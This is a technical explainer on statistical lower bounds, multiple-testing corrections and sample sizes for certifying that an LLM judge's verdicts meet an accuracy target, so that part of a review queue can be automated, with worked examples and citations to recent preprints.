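The Wald formula sets the lower bound too high. When a sample happens to contain too few errors, the observed accuracy rises and the estimated standard error falls, so the formula subtracts the least when it should subtract the most. If the sample has no errors, it subtracts nothing and returns 100%, whether the team labelled 52 items or 2. Brown and colleagues show that a large sample doesn't fix this. Their example is a process with a true defect rate of 0.5%, equivalent to a judge that is 99.5% accurate. With 591 observations,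 the two-sided 95% Wald interval contains the true value 94.5% of the time, but with 592 it does so only 79.2% of the time. Nearly all of those misses would put the judge's lower bound above its true accuracy. They also checked the conditions textbooks attach to the formula, such as at least five expected successes and failures, and found that these don't make it reliable.

Hoeffding's bound is far too strict for right-or-wrong verdicts. In the running example, it would allow 2 errors in 200 labels, where the exact bound allows 12. Hoeffding's bound holds for any quantity between 0 and 1, whatever its distribution, so it has to allow for the most variable case, an accuracy of 50%. The results of a judge with accuracy near 90% vary much less. Hoeffding's bound is useful when people grade the judge on a scale, for example with half credit for a partly correct verdict, because the binomial distribution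 doesn't apply to such scores.

The Jeffreys bound does well in the first sample but not in the second. A judge with a true accuracy just under 96.4% would get all 52 verdicts right about 15% of the time, and each time the bound would be too high. Brown and colleagues note this flaw and correct it by using the exact value when a sample has no errors, which changes the last entry for Jeffreys to 0.944.

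Samples without errors are common enough in practice for this to matter. The preprint *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade proposed ways of combining conflicting changes to a program. In a check on 292 cases with human labels, the judge never accepted a bad resolution. The preprint reports its precision, the share of accepted resolutions that were good, as 100% and concludes that an accepting verdict can be trusted. The judge was right in 228 cases (78.1%), so it accepted at most 228 resolutions. The exact lower bound on its precision would be 98.7% if it accepted all 228 and 94.2% if it accepted 50. In a separate sample, a "standalone-valid" version of the judge accepted 17 resolutions in one group of 20, and 2 of the 17 were bad.

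### Whether the Wilson bound is conservative

A 95% lower bound is conservative if it exceeds the judge's true accuracy in fewer than 5% of samples. A rule based on such a bound falsely certifies a judge just below the target less than 5% of the time. The exact bound is always conservative, but the table shows that Wilson's is not. With 200 labels, Wilson's bound reaches 90% at 187 correct verdicts, and a judge with exactly 90% accuracy gets at least that many right in 5.7% of samples.

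That excess depends on the number of labels. With 199 labels, the Wilson rule allows 12 errors, and the same judge passes in 3.4% of samples. With 200 labels it allows 13, and the rate jumps to 5.7%. The allowance stays at 13 up to 211 labels, while the rate falls steadily back to 3.4%. The number of errors must be a whole number, so no pass mark can give exactly 5%. *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* describes the resulting saw-tooth pattern and notes that it affects every method. Across sample sizes from 200 to 211, Wilson's rate averages 4.5%.

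The swings are larger near 100% accuracy, where very few errors decide the result. With a 95% target, the Wilson rule approves nothing on fewer than 52 labels, because even a perfect sample is too small. It passes 52 right out of 52, although a judge at exactly 95% accuracy has a 6.9% chance of achieving that (0.95^52). The exact bound requires at least 59 items to accept a perfect sample, which reduces that judge's chance of passing to 4.8%. The Wilson rule still allows no errors at 86 labels, where the judge's chance of passing is 1.2%. At 87 labels it allows one error, and the chance rises to 6.4%. The average chance of passing under the Wilson rule between 52 and 86 labels is 3.3%, well below the nominal 5%.

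The Wilson bound is therefore somewhat conservative on average at high accuracy, but it does not guarantee the stated confidence level for a particular sample size and target. Liu and Kott also found that one-sided 95% Wilson lower bounds computed from 30 observations tended to be too high when the true proportion was small and too low when it was large. Near 100%, the Wilson bound was less conservative than the exact bound.

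Their results also explain the case of 52 out of 52. If a judge is accurate enough, even the bound from a perfect sample lies below its true accuracy, so the bound can never be wrong. Just below that level of accuracy, every perfect sample gives a bound that is too high, and coverage (the proportion of samples in which the bound is correct) can drop suddenly. For a perfect sample, the Wilson formula reduces to n/(n + z²). With 30 labels, this gives a bound of 0.917, and a judge just below that accuracy produces a perfect sample 7.5% of the time. That rate is 9.1% with 10 labels and falls towards 6.7% as the sample grows, so it always stays above the intended 5%.

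Liu and Kott prefer three other methods when the proportion is above 80%. One is the mid-P bound, a version of the exact bound that counts only half the probability of the observed result. The other two are a formula by Cai, which corrects for skewness (the lopsided shape of the binomial distribution near its ends), and a similar formula of their own. These stay closer to 95% coverage over most of the range, but their coverage also drops in places. With 30 observations, it falls as low as 88% for Cai's formula and 90.1% for Liu and Kott's, compared with 92.5% for the Wilson bound in the same region. Replacing Wilson with either formula would therefore not help a team worried about false certification near 100% accuracy.

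The statistical literature can make the Wilson bound look better or worse than it is. Its good reputation comes mainly from studies of two-sided intervals. Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval for samples of up to 40, and *Bias, variance, and confidence intervals for efficiency estimators in particle physics experiments* (2021) finds that its coverage is close to the nominal level and only slightly above it on average. In a two-sided interval, an end that misses too often can be offset by one that misses too rarely, but a lower bound has only one end. Brown and colleagues point out that skewness is a secondary problem for two-sided intervals but can matter more for one-sided ones than the fact that counts are whole numbers.

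For this reason Thulin leaves the one-sided Wald and Wilson bounds out of his comparison, saying that they have "very poor performance" and citing a 2005 paper by Cai. That judgment is reasonable for a bound that has to work at every proportion, but it is too harsh for a team whose target is 90% or 95%. At those targets, skewness makes the Wilson lower bound too low, which is the safe direction. The number of errors can't fall below zero but can rise far above its average, so unusually good samples are rarer than the normal curve predicts. Wilson's pass mark is based on the normal curve, so it is slightly too high, apart from the effect of rounding.

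Brown and colleagues also report that the coverage of the two-sided Wilson interval drops to 83.8% when the true proportion is extremely close to 0 or 1. Near 1, the drop occurs because the upper end of the interval falls below the true proportion too often, so it doesn't affect a lower bound on accuracy.

### Choosing between Wilson and the exact bound

The choice depends on whether a team wants 95% to be the minimum coverage or the average. Agresti and Min give the traditional definition of a confidence interval, which requires coverage of at least the stated level whatever the true value is. The exact bound meets that definition. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) describes the alternative of aiming for the stated level on average, and calls it preferable for some applications. The Wilson interval does very well by that standard. In an example with 20 observations, the two-sided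 95% interval has an average coverage of 95.3%.

Brown and colleagues call the exact interval "wastefully conservative" unless a user insists on strict coverage. An unnecessarily low bound makes people review items that the judge could have handled, but the effect is small in the running example. Thulin calculates that an exact one-sided bound lies further from the true value than the better approximate bounds by about 1/(2n) on average, which is a quarter of a percentage point for 200 labels. With a 90% target and between 200 and 211 labels, the Wilson and exact rules disagree only when a sample of 200, 201 or 202 labels contains exactly 13 errors. The advantage of the exact rule is that it keeps the false certification rate below 5% at all twelve sample sizes, with an average of 3.9%.

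Thulin reports that some regulators require exact intervals because their coverage cannot fall below the stated level. He also gives the best argument against requiring them, which is that most statistical models only approximate reality, so their guarantees are approximate too. Statisticians therefore accept average coverage in most other problems. Counts of right and wrong results are unusual because the binomial model can be exactly right for them, so the guarantee can hold in practice. For a judge, this requires calibration items that are drawn at random and unrelated to one another. An exact bound does not correct for labelling whichever 200 items were easiest to reach, which is a much bigger problem than the difference between 187 and 188 right verdicts.

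Average coverage is also less relevant to this decision than to statistics in general, because it usually weights every true proportion from 0 to 100% equally. A team with a 90% target needs good coverage for judges whose accuracy is just under 90%, and good coverage at 40% does not help it. Averaging over sample sizes is more meaningful, because a team that uses the Wilson rule for many decisions with different numbers of labels can expect to falsely certify borderline judges close to 5% of the time in the long run. For a team with one queue and 200 labels, the rate is 5.7%.

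That team knows its target and sample size, so it can calculate the rate from the binomial distribution instead of relying on an average. If the rate for the Wilson pass mark exceeds 5%, the team can allow one error fewer. Here that means requiring 188 right verdicts instead of 187, as the exact bound also does, which lowers the rate to 3.2%. *Two-sided confidence interval of a binomial proportion* (2021) recommends the mid-P interval for estimating a proportion, but says that the exact interval may be better for comparing an observed proportion with a theoretical one in a controlled experiment. Checking a judge against a fixed accuracy target is much closer to the second task.

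The running example allows at most one false certification in twenty samples, whatever the judge's true accuracy, and only the exact and Hoeffding bounds guarantee that. The Wilson bound works well for reporting the accuracy of several judges side by side or calculating a pass mark by hand, where a false certification rate of 6% or 7% in an unlucky case does little harm. None of these bounds accounts for searching through several cutoffs, which needs the correction described in "From a bound to an automated share".

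## From a bound to an automated share

In the running example, an all-or-nothing gate automates nothing, but a cutoff still lets the team automate part of the queue. The Wilson formula works at any cutoff if n is the number of labelled items above it and p is the accuracy observed on those items.

| Labelled items above the cutoff | Automated share | Wrong verdicts | Wilson lower bound | Chance of so few errors at 90% accuracy |
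|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 40% | 1 | 0.946 | 0.2% |
| 120 | 60% | 5 | 0.917 | 1.6% |
| 150 | 75% | 9 | 0.8996 | 6.0% |
| 200 | 100% | 16 | 0.883 | 21% |

The Wilson bound reaches the 90% target at the first two cutoffs. The exact bound passes a cutoff when the chance in the last column is at most 5%, which leads to the same four decisions. The top 150 fail by one verdict, because the Wilson bound requires 142 correct verdicts and the judge got 141.

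The largest share that passes is therefore 60%, or 6,000 items. Picking the largest passing share is not a defensible method, although the answer it gives here is defensible.

### Why a search spends the 5% more than once

Each bound in the table has a separate 5% risk of being too high. Suppose the judge score is useless and the true accuracy is just below 90% at every cutoff, so any approval is a mistake. The Wilson rule would pass the top 80 in 3.5% of samples, the top 120 in 3.8%, the top 150 in 3.1% and all 200 in 5.7%. A team that takes the largest passing share makes a mistake whenever at least one of the four passes, which happens in 9.2% of samples with the Wilson bound and 7.6% with the exact bound.

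These totals are lower than the sum of the four risks because the groups overlap. The top 120 items include the top 80, so a lucky run of labels tends to make several cutoffs look better at once.

Statisticians treat this as a multiple testing problem. For each cutoff, they test the hypothesis that the judge's true accuracy on items above the cutoff is lower than the target, and the team automates only where the data reject that hypothesis. Jung and colleagues credit this formulation to earlier work, including *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2022). They describe their procedure as close to the one Geifman and El-Yaniv used for image classifiers in 2017, with a different correction for the search over cutoffs.

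Both corrections that use the whole calibration set require a list of cutoffs fixed before anyone looks at the labels. Because the judge scores the entire queue, the team can put the cutoffs at the scores that separate the top 4,000, 6,000 and 7,500 items from the rest, and add the option of automating everything.

### Bonferroni: dividing the risk

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of cutoffs. With four cutoffs, each gets 1.25%, which raises z in the Wilson formula from 1.645 to 2.24. The bound for the top 80 falls to 0.919 and still passes. The bound for the top 120 falls to 0.896 and fails, so the team automates 40% of the queue instead of 60%.

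The correction is valid because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. The team can then pick any cutoff that passes, in any order and for any reason. But the method counts four risks separately even when the groups overlap. With the useless score above, its chance of a false certification is at most 2.1%, less than half of what the team was willing to accept.

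Lowering the permitted risk reduces the automated share more when the judge's accuracy is close to the target. Badshah and colleagues report the effect of lowering it from 5% to 1%, as a Bonferroni correction would for five cutoffs. Qwen3-8B judged answers to questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts. With an error budget of 15%, the automated share fell from 49% to 37%. With a budget of 25%, it fell only from 96% to 93%.

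### Testing cutoffs in a fixed order

Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing the risk. The team lists its cutoffs in order, usually from the strictest to the loosest, and tests each at the full 5%. It stops at the first failure and automates down to the last cutoff that passed. In the running example, the top 80 and top 120 pass but the top 150 fail, so the team automates 60%.

Every step can use the full 5% error allowance because the procedure stops at the first failure. Call a cutoff bad if its true accuracy is below the target. The team can approve a bad cutoff only if the first bad one on the list passes its test. Which cutoff that is depends on the judge and the queue, so it does not vary with the sample. With an exact bound, a fixed bad cutoff has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the total risk of approving any bad cutoff is also at most 5%.

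The team has to fix the order of the tests in advance and obey the stopping rule. It may begin with the whole queue, but in the example that test fails, so the team automates nothing. If it instead keeps tightening the cutoff until something passes, it is again taking the largest passing share.

Jung and colleagues use this method, which they take from a 1991 paper by Peter Bauer on clinical trials. They start with a very high confidence cutoff, such as 0.999, and compute the exact upper bound on the rate of disagreement with people at each step as they lower it, until the bound exceeds the error budget. They chose this over Bonferroni because dividing the risk among many cutoffs may be too conservative.

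If the first cutoff is too strict, it may leave too few labelled items for the bound to reach the target. Suppose only 20 labelled items are above the team's first cutoff. Even if the judge got all 20 right, the Wilson bound would be 0.881, which is below the target. The procedure would stop and certify nothing, although the top 80 and top 120 would both have passed. With a 90% target and no errors, the first group needs at least 25 labelled items under the Wilson rule and 29 under the exact one.

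Applied literally, the formula in Jung and colleagues' paper has this weakness because it requires the bound to pass at every stricter cutoff, including any with only one labelled item above it. A team should therefore start at a cutoff with enough labelled items above it for the judge to make a few errors and still pass. In the running example, 80 items allow three errors. The team can choose this starting point without reading the labels, by counting the labelled items above each score.

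### Whether accuracy has to fall steadily

When Jung and colleagues introduce fixed-sequence testing, they remark that the error rate is "near-monotonic", meaning that it tends to rise as the cutoff loosens. Jin and colleagues argue that the guarantee depends on this assumption and that real judges violate it. They grouped GPT-4's verdicts by confidence and found that agreement with people was not always higher in the more confident groups. This held for two different confidence scores, both on data from Jung and colleagues and on 500 further examples.

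The objection is right that accuracy may not rise steadily with the confidence score, but the guarantee doesn't require it to. The argument from the first bad cutoff doesn't assume that later cutoffs are also bad. If accuracy dips below the target and then recovers, the cutoffs in the dip still have to pass the test before the team can reach any later one. The proof in Jung and colleagues' appendix doesn't assume monotonic risk either. But it proves the bound for one fixed cutoff and then applies it to a cutoff chosen using the labels, a gap that the argument from the first bad cutoff fills.

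A dip does reduce the automated share. Suppose 4 of the 5 errors in the top 120 had been among the top 80. The bound for the top 80 would be 0.893, so the first test would fail and the team would automate nothing. The top 120 would still contain only 5 errors, so it would have passed if the team had started there.

A team that distrusts its highest scores can run two sequences, one starting at the top 80 and the other at the top 120, with a 2.5% risk for each. If the first sequence failed at its first step, the second would still certify the top 120, because 5 or fewer errors in 120 would have only a 1.6% chance if accuracy were 90%. With the original data, this precaution doesn't reduce the automated share, because both sequences end at 60%.

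A dip in accuracy within one confidence group also matters less when the group is far down the list, because the test measures the accuracy of everything above the cutoff and so averages the weak group with the better ones above it. A dip in the top group is the dangerous case, because no group above it can compensate.

If the calibration items are a random sample and the team follows the stopping rule, poor ranking should reduce the share of items automated but not break the guarantee. This limits how much poor ranking can explain in Jin and colleagues' experiments, where the earlier method met its target in only 46.9% of runs on one dataset. The low rate may partly reflect how the experiments scored runs that automated nothing. In Jung and colleagues' results on chatbot replies, Mistral-7B with a point-estimate cutoff automated 0.0% of the items and succeeded in 0.0% of runs, which suggests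 that runs automating nothing counted as failures. If Jin and colleagues scored runs the same way, some of their failures may be harmless. Others could come from measuring accuracy on a limited number of test items, or from calibration data that did not match the test data.

Their remedy is useful in either case. They train a small neural network to turn the judge's answers under many different prompts into one score. Training penalises every pair in which a wrong verdict scores higher than a right one, or falls below it by less than a set margin. In their 10,000-trial simulation, noisier rankings produced more violations of the steady pattern, so a better ranking should let a fixed sequence run further before it stops.

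### Choosing on one sample and checking on another

With sample splitting, the team chooses a cutoff using one part of its labels and computes a single bound at that cutoff using the other part. This bound needs no correction.

Only the second part has to support a guarantee, so the team can choose the cutoff any way it likes, including by trying thousands of options, using old labels from a different project or relying on intuition. A poor choice may fail the check, but it cannot make the check less reliable. If the check fails, the team cannot test another cutoff on the same labels at the full 5%.

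With 200 labels, splitting makes the check less likely to succeed. If each part gets 100, the second part has about 60 labelled items above the 60% cutoff, and the Wilson rule allows 2 errors among them. If the true accuracy above the cutoff is 95.8%, as observed, the check succeeds in 54% of samples, compared with 77% for a single check on all 120 items above the cutoff. The exact rule allows only 1 error in 60, so its success rate after splitting is 28%.

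Splitting is more attractive when the search has more than one dimension, because there may be no obvious order from strict to loose. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied such a case in *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*. A language model answers each mathematics problem many times, and their system tries to prove the answers in Lean, a programming language whose software checks formal proofs. The system then uses three cutoffs to decide whether to accept the most frequent proved answer. They apply to how many of the sampled answers could be written as valid Lean statements, how many were proved, and how far the proved answer leads the most common unproved one.

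The study considered 125 combinations of these cutoffs, with an error budget of 15% and a 5% risk. The Bonferroni correction divides that risk equally among the combinations, leaving 0.04% for each. At that level, a combination needs at least 49 accepted answers with no errors, compared with 19 for a single test at 5%. The calibration set had 151 problems, and the system proved an answer for only 28% of problems, or about 42 of the 151. Bonferroni was therefore very unlikely to certify any combination, and it certified none in 20 random divisions of the data.

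The split version, called "dev-then-cal" in the preprint, succeeded in 12 of the 20. It accepted about 21% of the problems, and 93% of the accepted answers were correct. The comparison favours splitting somewhat, because that version used a separate development set to choose its cutoffs and kept all 151 calibration problems for the check. A team with a fixed number of labels would have to use some of them for the development set.

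A better translator into Lean helped more than the change of statistical method. With a specialised model that reached 79% coverage, even Bonferroni succeeded in 17 of the 20 divisions, and the system accepted about 48% of problems at 98% accuracy. Bourigault and colleagues also point out that the model's most frequent answer was right 91% of the time. Since accuracy was already high without any proofs, the benefit here is the certificate.

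Their results also show that a guarantee depends little on what the score means. In a manual audit, only about 43% of the smaller model's proofs were faithful to the original problem, and many of the others proved something trivial. The bound is still valid because it is based on how many final answers match the reference answers, regardless of what the proofs established.

### An uncorrected search over two cutoffs

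Badshah and colleagues' *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, a preprint from August 2026, uses two procedures to choose cutoffs. When the judge relies only on its own knowledge, the method tests values of a single cutoff in a fixed order and stops at the first failure. The full system adds a second cutoff for verdicts that the judge reaches after a web search. It tries every pair of cutoffs and, among the pairs whose exact bound passes, takes the one that automates the most items, without correcting for the number of pairs tried.

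The guarantee in the preprint covers any pair of cutoffs fixed in advance but not the best pair found by a search, so the preprint also reports a Bonferroni version. That version is very strict, because 1,000 calibration items can give up to a million pairs, which leaves a risk of 0.000005% for each. At an error budget of 5%, a pair would then need 328 accepted verdicts without an error, compared with 59 for a single test.

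In the experiments, the uncorrected search kept the average error rate over 100 random splits within the budget for all 32 combinations of judge, answering model and dataset. But the guarantee applies to individual calibration sets, and an average does not show how often single runs exceeded the budget. At a budget of 20%, average error rates were often around 18%, with a standard deviation of one or two percentage points between runs. If the results were normally distributed, between 2% and 16% of runs would exceed the budget, so the failure rate could be above or below the 5% that the guarantee allows.

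A team could correct for searching over many pairs with a less conservative method than Bonferroni. It could use separate labels to choose a short sequence of pairs, ordered from cautious to permissive, and then test them in that order.

### Most calibration sets or the average

All three remedies aim for a high-probability guarantee, meaning that the error rate among automated items is within budget in at least 95% of calibration sets. Conformal risk control (Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) instead keeps the error rate within budget on average over calibration sets. SCOPE, an earlier method by Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) for judges that compare two responses, also aims for this kind of average guarantee, as do the methods in *LEC* and by Huang and colleagues.

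The two guarantees can differ a lot for a single team. Suppose a method produces an error rate of 6% with half of all calibration sets and 14% with the other half. Its average error rate is 10%, which meets a 10% budget, but a team using it has a 50% chance of exceeding that budget. In the running example, the *LEC* rule automates the whole queue, while fixed-sequence testing stops at 60%.

A high-probability guarantee is usually stricter than a guarantee on the average error rate, but it does not imply one. It limits how often a team exceeds its budget, but not by how much. For example, a method could have an error rate of 9.9% with 95% of calibration sets and 30% with the remaining 5%. It would satisfy the high-probability guarantee, although its average error rate would be 10.9%.

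A guarantee that holds on average can be enough for a team whose costs are proportional to its errors, but only if it recalibrates often. A team that calibrates once and keeps the cutoff for a year relies on a single calibration sample, so an unrepresentative sample affects every batch that year. The running example has one queue and one calibration set, so a high-probability guarantee fits it better.

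### Ranking, rescaling and ties

Poor ranking shrinks the automated share without weakening the guarantee. If the 16 errors in the running example had been spread evenly through the list, the top 80 would have contained six or seven of them. No cutoff would have passed, so the share would have been zero instead of 60%. Badshah and colleagues saw a similar effect on HotpotQA. At an error budget of 10%, the share rose from 4% to 44% when they replaced their usual score with one trained to predict whether the verdict was correct.

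A common measure of ranking is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. Ranking is different from calibration in the probability-forecasting sense, where 80% of verdicts with a score of 0.8 should be correct.

A confidence score can become much better calibrated without ranking items much better, as Jung and colleagues' results show. Their method, Simulated Annotators, prompts the judge several times, each time with examples of a different person's preferences, and averages the resulting probabilities. For GPT-4 on summaries, it reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy to 0.039, from 0.196 with the model's own probability, but raised the AUROC only from 0.731 to 0.755. On general chat responses, the AUROC improved more, from 0.642 to 0.723. A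 smaller gap makes the scores easier to interpret, but the team can automate more only if the ranking improves or the judge becomes more accurate.

Rescaling the scores therefore cannot help if it preserves their order. *JEV-as-a-Judge* tested temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of a verdict by a fitted constant to make the probabilities more or less extreme. The rescaled probabilities fitted the results much better on a set of factual questions but worse on two sets of preference comparisons. When a verdict has two possible labels, temperature scaling preserves the order within each workload, so the automated share stays the same. In a queue that mixes workloads, however, using a different constant for each workload moves some items past others, which can improve or damage the ranking.

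Tied scores limit the possible cutoffs. If items 81 to 150 in the running example all had the same score, the team could not place a cutoff after item 120. It would have to choose between the top 80 and the top 150, and since the top 150 fail, the automated share would drop from 60% to 40%.

Ties are common among judges that report very high confidence. In the tests of JEV, 2,332 of 4,850 items had a confidence of exactly 1, and 97.8% of those verdicts were right. For a 90% target, this tie is harmless and gives a fixed sequence a large first group to test. For a 99% target, it prevents any automation, because even the strictest cutoff includes all 2,332 items. Splitting them at random would not help, since each part would also be about 97.8% accurate. The team would need a second score that carries new information about those items.

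### Passing uncertain items to a stronger judge

Jung and colleagues give each judge in their cascade its own cutoff. They calibrate the first judge, remove the items it would handle, calibrate the second judge on what remains, and so on. With three judges, each stage gets a third of the permitted risk. The overall error rate is a weighted average of the rates at each stage, so if every stage's rate is within the limit, the cascade's rate is too.

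In the running example, a team with two judges would allow each a 2.5% risk. The first judge would still pass at the top 120, leaving 80 labelled items for the second. To automate all 80, the second judge could make at most 2 errors on them. The first judge made 11, so the second would have to be much more accurate on items that were hard for the first.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* instead compares its cascade with using the stronger and much more expensive judge, GPT-6 Astra, for everything, and aims to lose no more than two percentage points of accuracy. GPT-6 Astra has no cutoff, so its verdict stands on every item it receives. For each labelled item, the study records whether the cascade did better than GPT-6 Astra, worse or the same. It then picks the loosest cutoff at which a lower bound on the average difference stays above −2 points.

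With about 100 labels, choosing the cutoff by the observed difference alone caused a loss of more than two points in about 45% of simulated draws. Using the bound reduced this to about 5%. In a preplanned test on 570 new comparisons, the cascade exactly matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2%, while JEV alone reached 76.1%. The cascade had to escalate 74% of the items to do so and saved about a quarter of GPT-6's fee.

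That study uses a Wald bound, which does not allow for sampling error if the cascade and GPT-6 do equally well on all 100 labelled items. An exact bound would allow for losses on up to 3% of items, more than the two points the team meant to tolerate. The study also describes no correction for trying several cutoffs. Its results are good despite both problems, but they come from a few benchmarks and do not replace a guarantee.

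A cascade that matches GPT-6 can also miss a target set against human labels. On one of the two new workloads, GPT-6 was right on only 88.2% of the items, so a cascade that copied it perfectly would miss a 90% target. A stronger judge can also make the same mistakes as a weaker one. On the 2,332 items where JEV's confidence was 1, JEV and GPT-6 were either both right or both wrong on all but 2, so escalating those items would have corrected almost none of the errors. To use a cascade in the running example, the team would have to check the second judge's verdicts against the team's own reference labels and have people review the items that neither judge can settle.

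## How the size of the calibration set changes the answer

In the running example, the judge was right on 94% of the top 150 labelled items, but the Wilson bound fell just short of the 90% target. With a few more labels and the same observed accuracy, that cutoff would have passed. When there are fewer labels, the bound lies further below the observed accuracy, so a judge must exceed the target by more before a team can certify it.

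### How the bound rises with more labels

Suppose the judge is right on 95% of the labelled items above a cutoff.

| Labelled items above the cutoff | Wilson lower bound | Distance below 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.901 | 4.9 points |
| 400 | 0.929 | 2.1 points |
| 1,600 | 0.940 | 1.0 point |

Each row has four times as many labels as the one before, and the distance falls by slightly more than half. The standard error has n under a square root, so halving it takes four times as many labels. The distance falls a little faster than that because the imaginary items in the Wilson formula also lose influence as the real sample grows. The first 300 extra labels raise the bound by 2.8 points, but the next 1,200 raise it by only 1.1.

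Rearranging the pass mark gives the number of labels at which an observed accuracy p is high enough for a target T:

n ≥ z² × T(1−T) / (p−T)²

With a 90% target, this comes to about 98 labels at an observed accuracy of 95%, 152 at 94%, 609 at 92% and 2,435 at 91%. The team had 150 labels above its 75% cutoff, about two short of the 152 needed at 94%. It would have needed about three times its 200 labels to automate the whole queue at an observed accuracy of 92%.

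Only labelled items above the cutoff count toward n. To reach an n of 400, a team has to label about 667 random items if the cutoff automates 60% of the queue, and about 4,000 if it automates 10%. Once the team has fixed its cutoff, it can reduce this number by drawing its remaining labels at random from the items above it. Labelling items below the cutoff adds little work if they come from the same queue, because people would have reviewed them anyway. Rare classes and related items reduce the useful number of labels further, as the next two sections explain.

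### The smallest sample that can pass

If a sample of n items has no errors, the Wilson lower bound is n/(n + z²), which reaches the target T when n is at least z² × T/(1−T). The exact bound reaches the target when Tⁿ is at most 0.05. The table also gives the smallest samples that can pass with one error.

| Target | No errors, Wilson | No errors, exact | One error, Wilson | One error, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
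| 90% | 25 | 29 | 42 | 46 |
| 95% | 52 | 59 | 87 | 93 |
| 99% | 268 | 299 | 446 | 473 |

The number of labels needed is roughly inversely proportional to the allowed error rate, so a 99% target needs about ten times as many labels as a 90% target. The two bounds differ for the reasons given in "The Wilson lower bound and its alternatives".

These minimum sizes are too small to plan on, because even a very good judge makes occasional mistakes. A judge whose error rate is half the error budget, such as a 95% accurate judge facing a 90% target, would get 25 out of 25 right in only 28% of samples. For the other two targets, with 52 and 268 labels, the chances of a sample with no mistakes are 27% and 26%.

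Published advice on how many labels to collect is often meant for purposes other than certifying that a judge meets an accuracy target. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends at least 30 human labels per condition when the labels are used to correct a judge's average scores. With 30 labels and a 90% target, only a perfect sample passes, and a 95% accurate judge produces one 21% of the time. With a 95% target, even a perfect sample of 30 fails. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculates how many human ratings a study needs for a chosen precision when a judge's ratings supplement them. In *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, Unell, Dullerud and colleagues limit the number of labels needed to measure the intraclass correlation, which describes how closely two sets of ratings agree. They also report that choosing which items to label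 improved the precision of this measure by up to 41% over random sampling. The bounds in this section assume random sampling, so a team that chose its items would need a different formula.

### Planning for a good judge to pass

To choose a sample size, a team has to guess how accurate the judge is and decide what chance a judge that accurate should have of passing. Statisticians call this chance the power of the test, and 80% is a common choice.

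The judge passes when its observed accuracy is at least T + 1.645√(T(1−T)/n). If its true accuracy is a, its observed accuracy averages a, with a standard error of √(a(1−a)/n). In 80% of samples it is higher than a minus 0.842 standard errors. The sample is therefore large enough when that value equals the pass mark:

a − 0.842√(a(1−a)/n) = T + 1.645√(T(1−T)/n)

Solving for n gives:

n = [(1.645√(T(1−T)) + 0.842√(a(1−a))) / (a−T)]²

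For a target of 90% and a true accuracy of 95%, the numerator is 0.4935 + 0.1834 = 0.677. Dividing by 0.05 and squaring gives about 183 labels. If the true accuracy is 92%, only two points above the target, the same calculation gives about 1,300 labels.

| True accuracy above the cutoff | Labels for an 80% chance, 90% target | Labels for an 80% chance, 95% target |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 1,300 | cannot be certified |
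| 94% | 300 | cannot be certified |
| 95% | 183 | cannot be certified |
| 96% | 120 | 2,740 |
| 97% | 83 | 630 |
| 98% | 58 | 252 |

*Sample sizes required*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, gives the same formula for checking the defect rate of a production line. In its example, a manager wants a 90% chance of noticing that the defect rate has risen from 10% to 20%, which takes 102 items. A correction for counts being whole numbers adds 1/(difference in rates), bringing the total to 112. The same correction would raise 183 to 203, but the uncorrected figure is already close. With 183 labels, both the Wilson and exact rules allow 11 errors, and a 95% accurate judge stays within that limit in 79% of samples.

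The formula is less reliable for small samples. The statistical software company SAS warns in its documentation that adding a few observations can reduce the power of an exact binomial test, and the Wilson rule behaves the same way. It allows 13 errors at every sample size from 200 to 211, so the chance that a 95% accurate judge passes falls from 87% to 83% over that range. In very small samples, a single label can matter a lot. With a 90% target, a 99% accurate judge passes 66% of the time on 41 labels, when no errors are allowed, and 93% of the time on 42, when one error is allowed.

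A team can avoid these surprises by calculating the binomial probabilities for a few sample sizes near the formula's answer. Krishnamoorthy and Peng, in *Some Properties of the Exact and Score Methods for Binomial Proportion*, tabulate sample sizes at 80% power for the exact test and for the score test, which underlies the Wilson bound. A'Hern (2001), in *Sample size tables for exact single-stage phase II designs*, provides exact tables for small clinical trials that decide whether a treatment works often enough to study further. He prefers them to older tables based on the normal approximation, with which a trial could accept a treatment even though its final confidence interval still included the success rate the trial was meant to rule out.

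### What a failed test means

With 200 labels, a judge with a true accuracy of 92% passes the Wilson rule in 26% of samples and the exact rule in 18%, even though it meets the 90% target. The judge in the running example was therefore likely to fail the all-or-nothing gate even if its true accuracy was the 92% the team observed.

Extra labels mainly help good judges pass. A judge just below the target has about a 5% chance of passing at any sample size. The chance that a 92% accurate judge passes rises from 26% with 200 labels to 40% with 400, 63% with 800 and 81% with 1,300.

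A team can also compute an upper bound to find out whether a judge failed because it was bad or because there were too few labels. In the running example, the 95% upper bound on overall accuracy is 94.6%, so the data are compatible with an accuracy well above the target. With 200 labels, 13 or fewer errors are enough to certify the judge, and 27 or more are enough to conclude that its accuracy is below 90%. The judge made 16 errors, which is within the inconclusive range of 14 to 26.

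*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. Its method tests whether a company can deploy an AI agent with a given amount of human review, and it classifies a failed test as either "not qualified" or "insufficient evidence". Users cannot adjust the cutoff on the cases used for the test, and any change requires new cases.

One result shows a near miss that more labels could not realistically fix. Agents audited patient records, and the method sent their less confident answers to human reviewers, who were assumed to be right 90% of the time. The target was 76% accuracy for agents and reviewers combined. On 375 held-out cases, the system using GLM-5.2 reached 76.2%, but its lower bound was 72.5%. If accuracy stayed at 76.2%, the gap between it and the lower bound would have to shrink from 3.7 points to 0.2 to meet the target. Because the gap shrinks with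 the square root of the number of cases, this would take about 340 times as many cases, or nearly 130,000.

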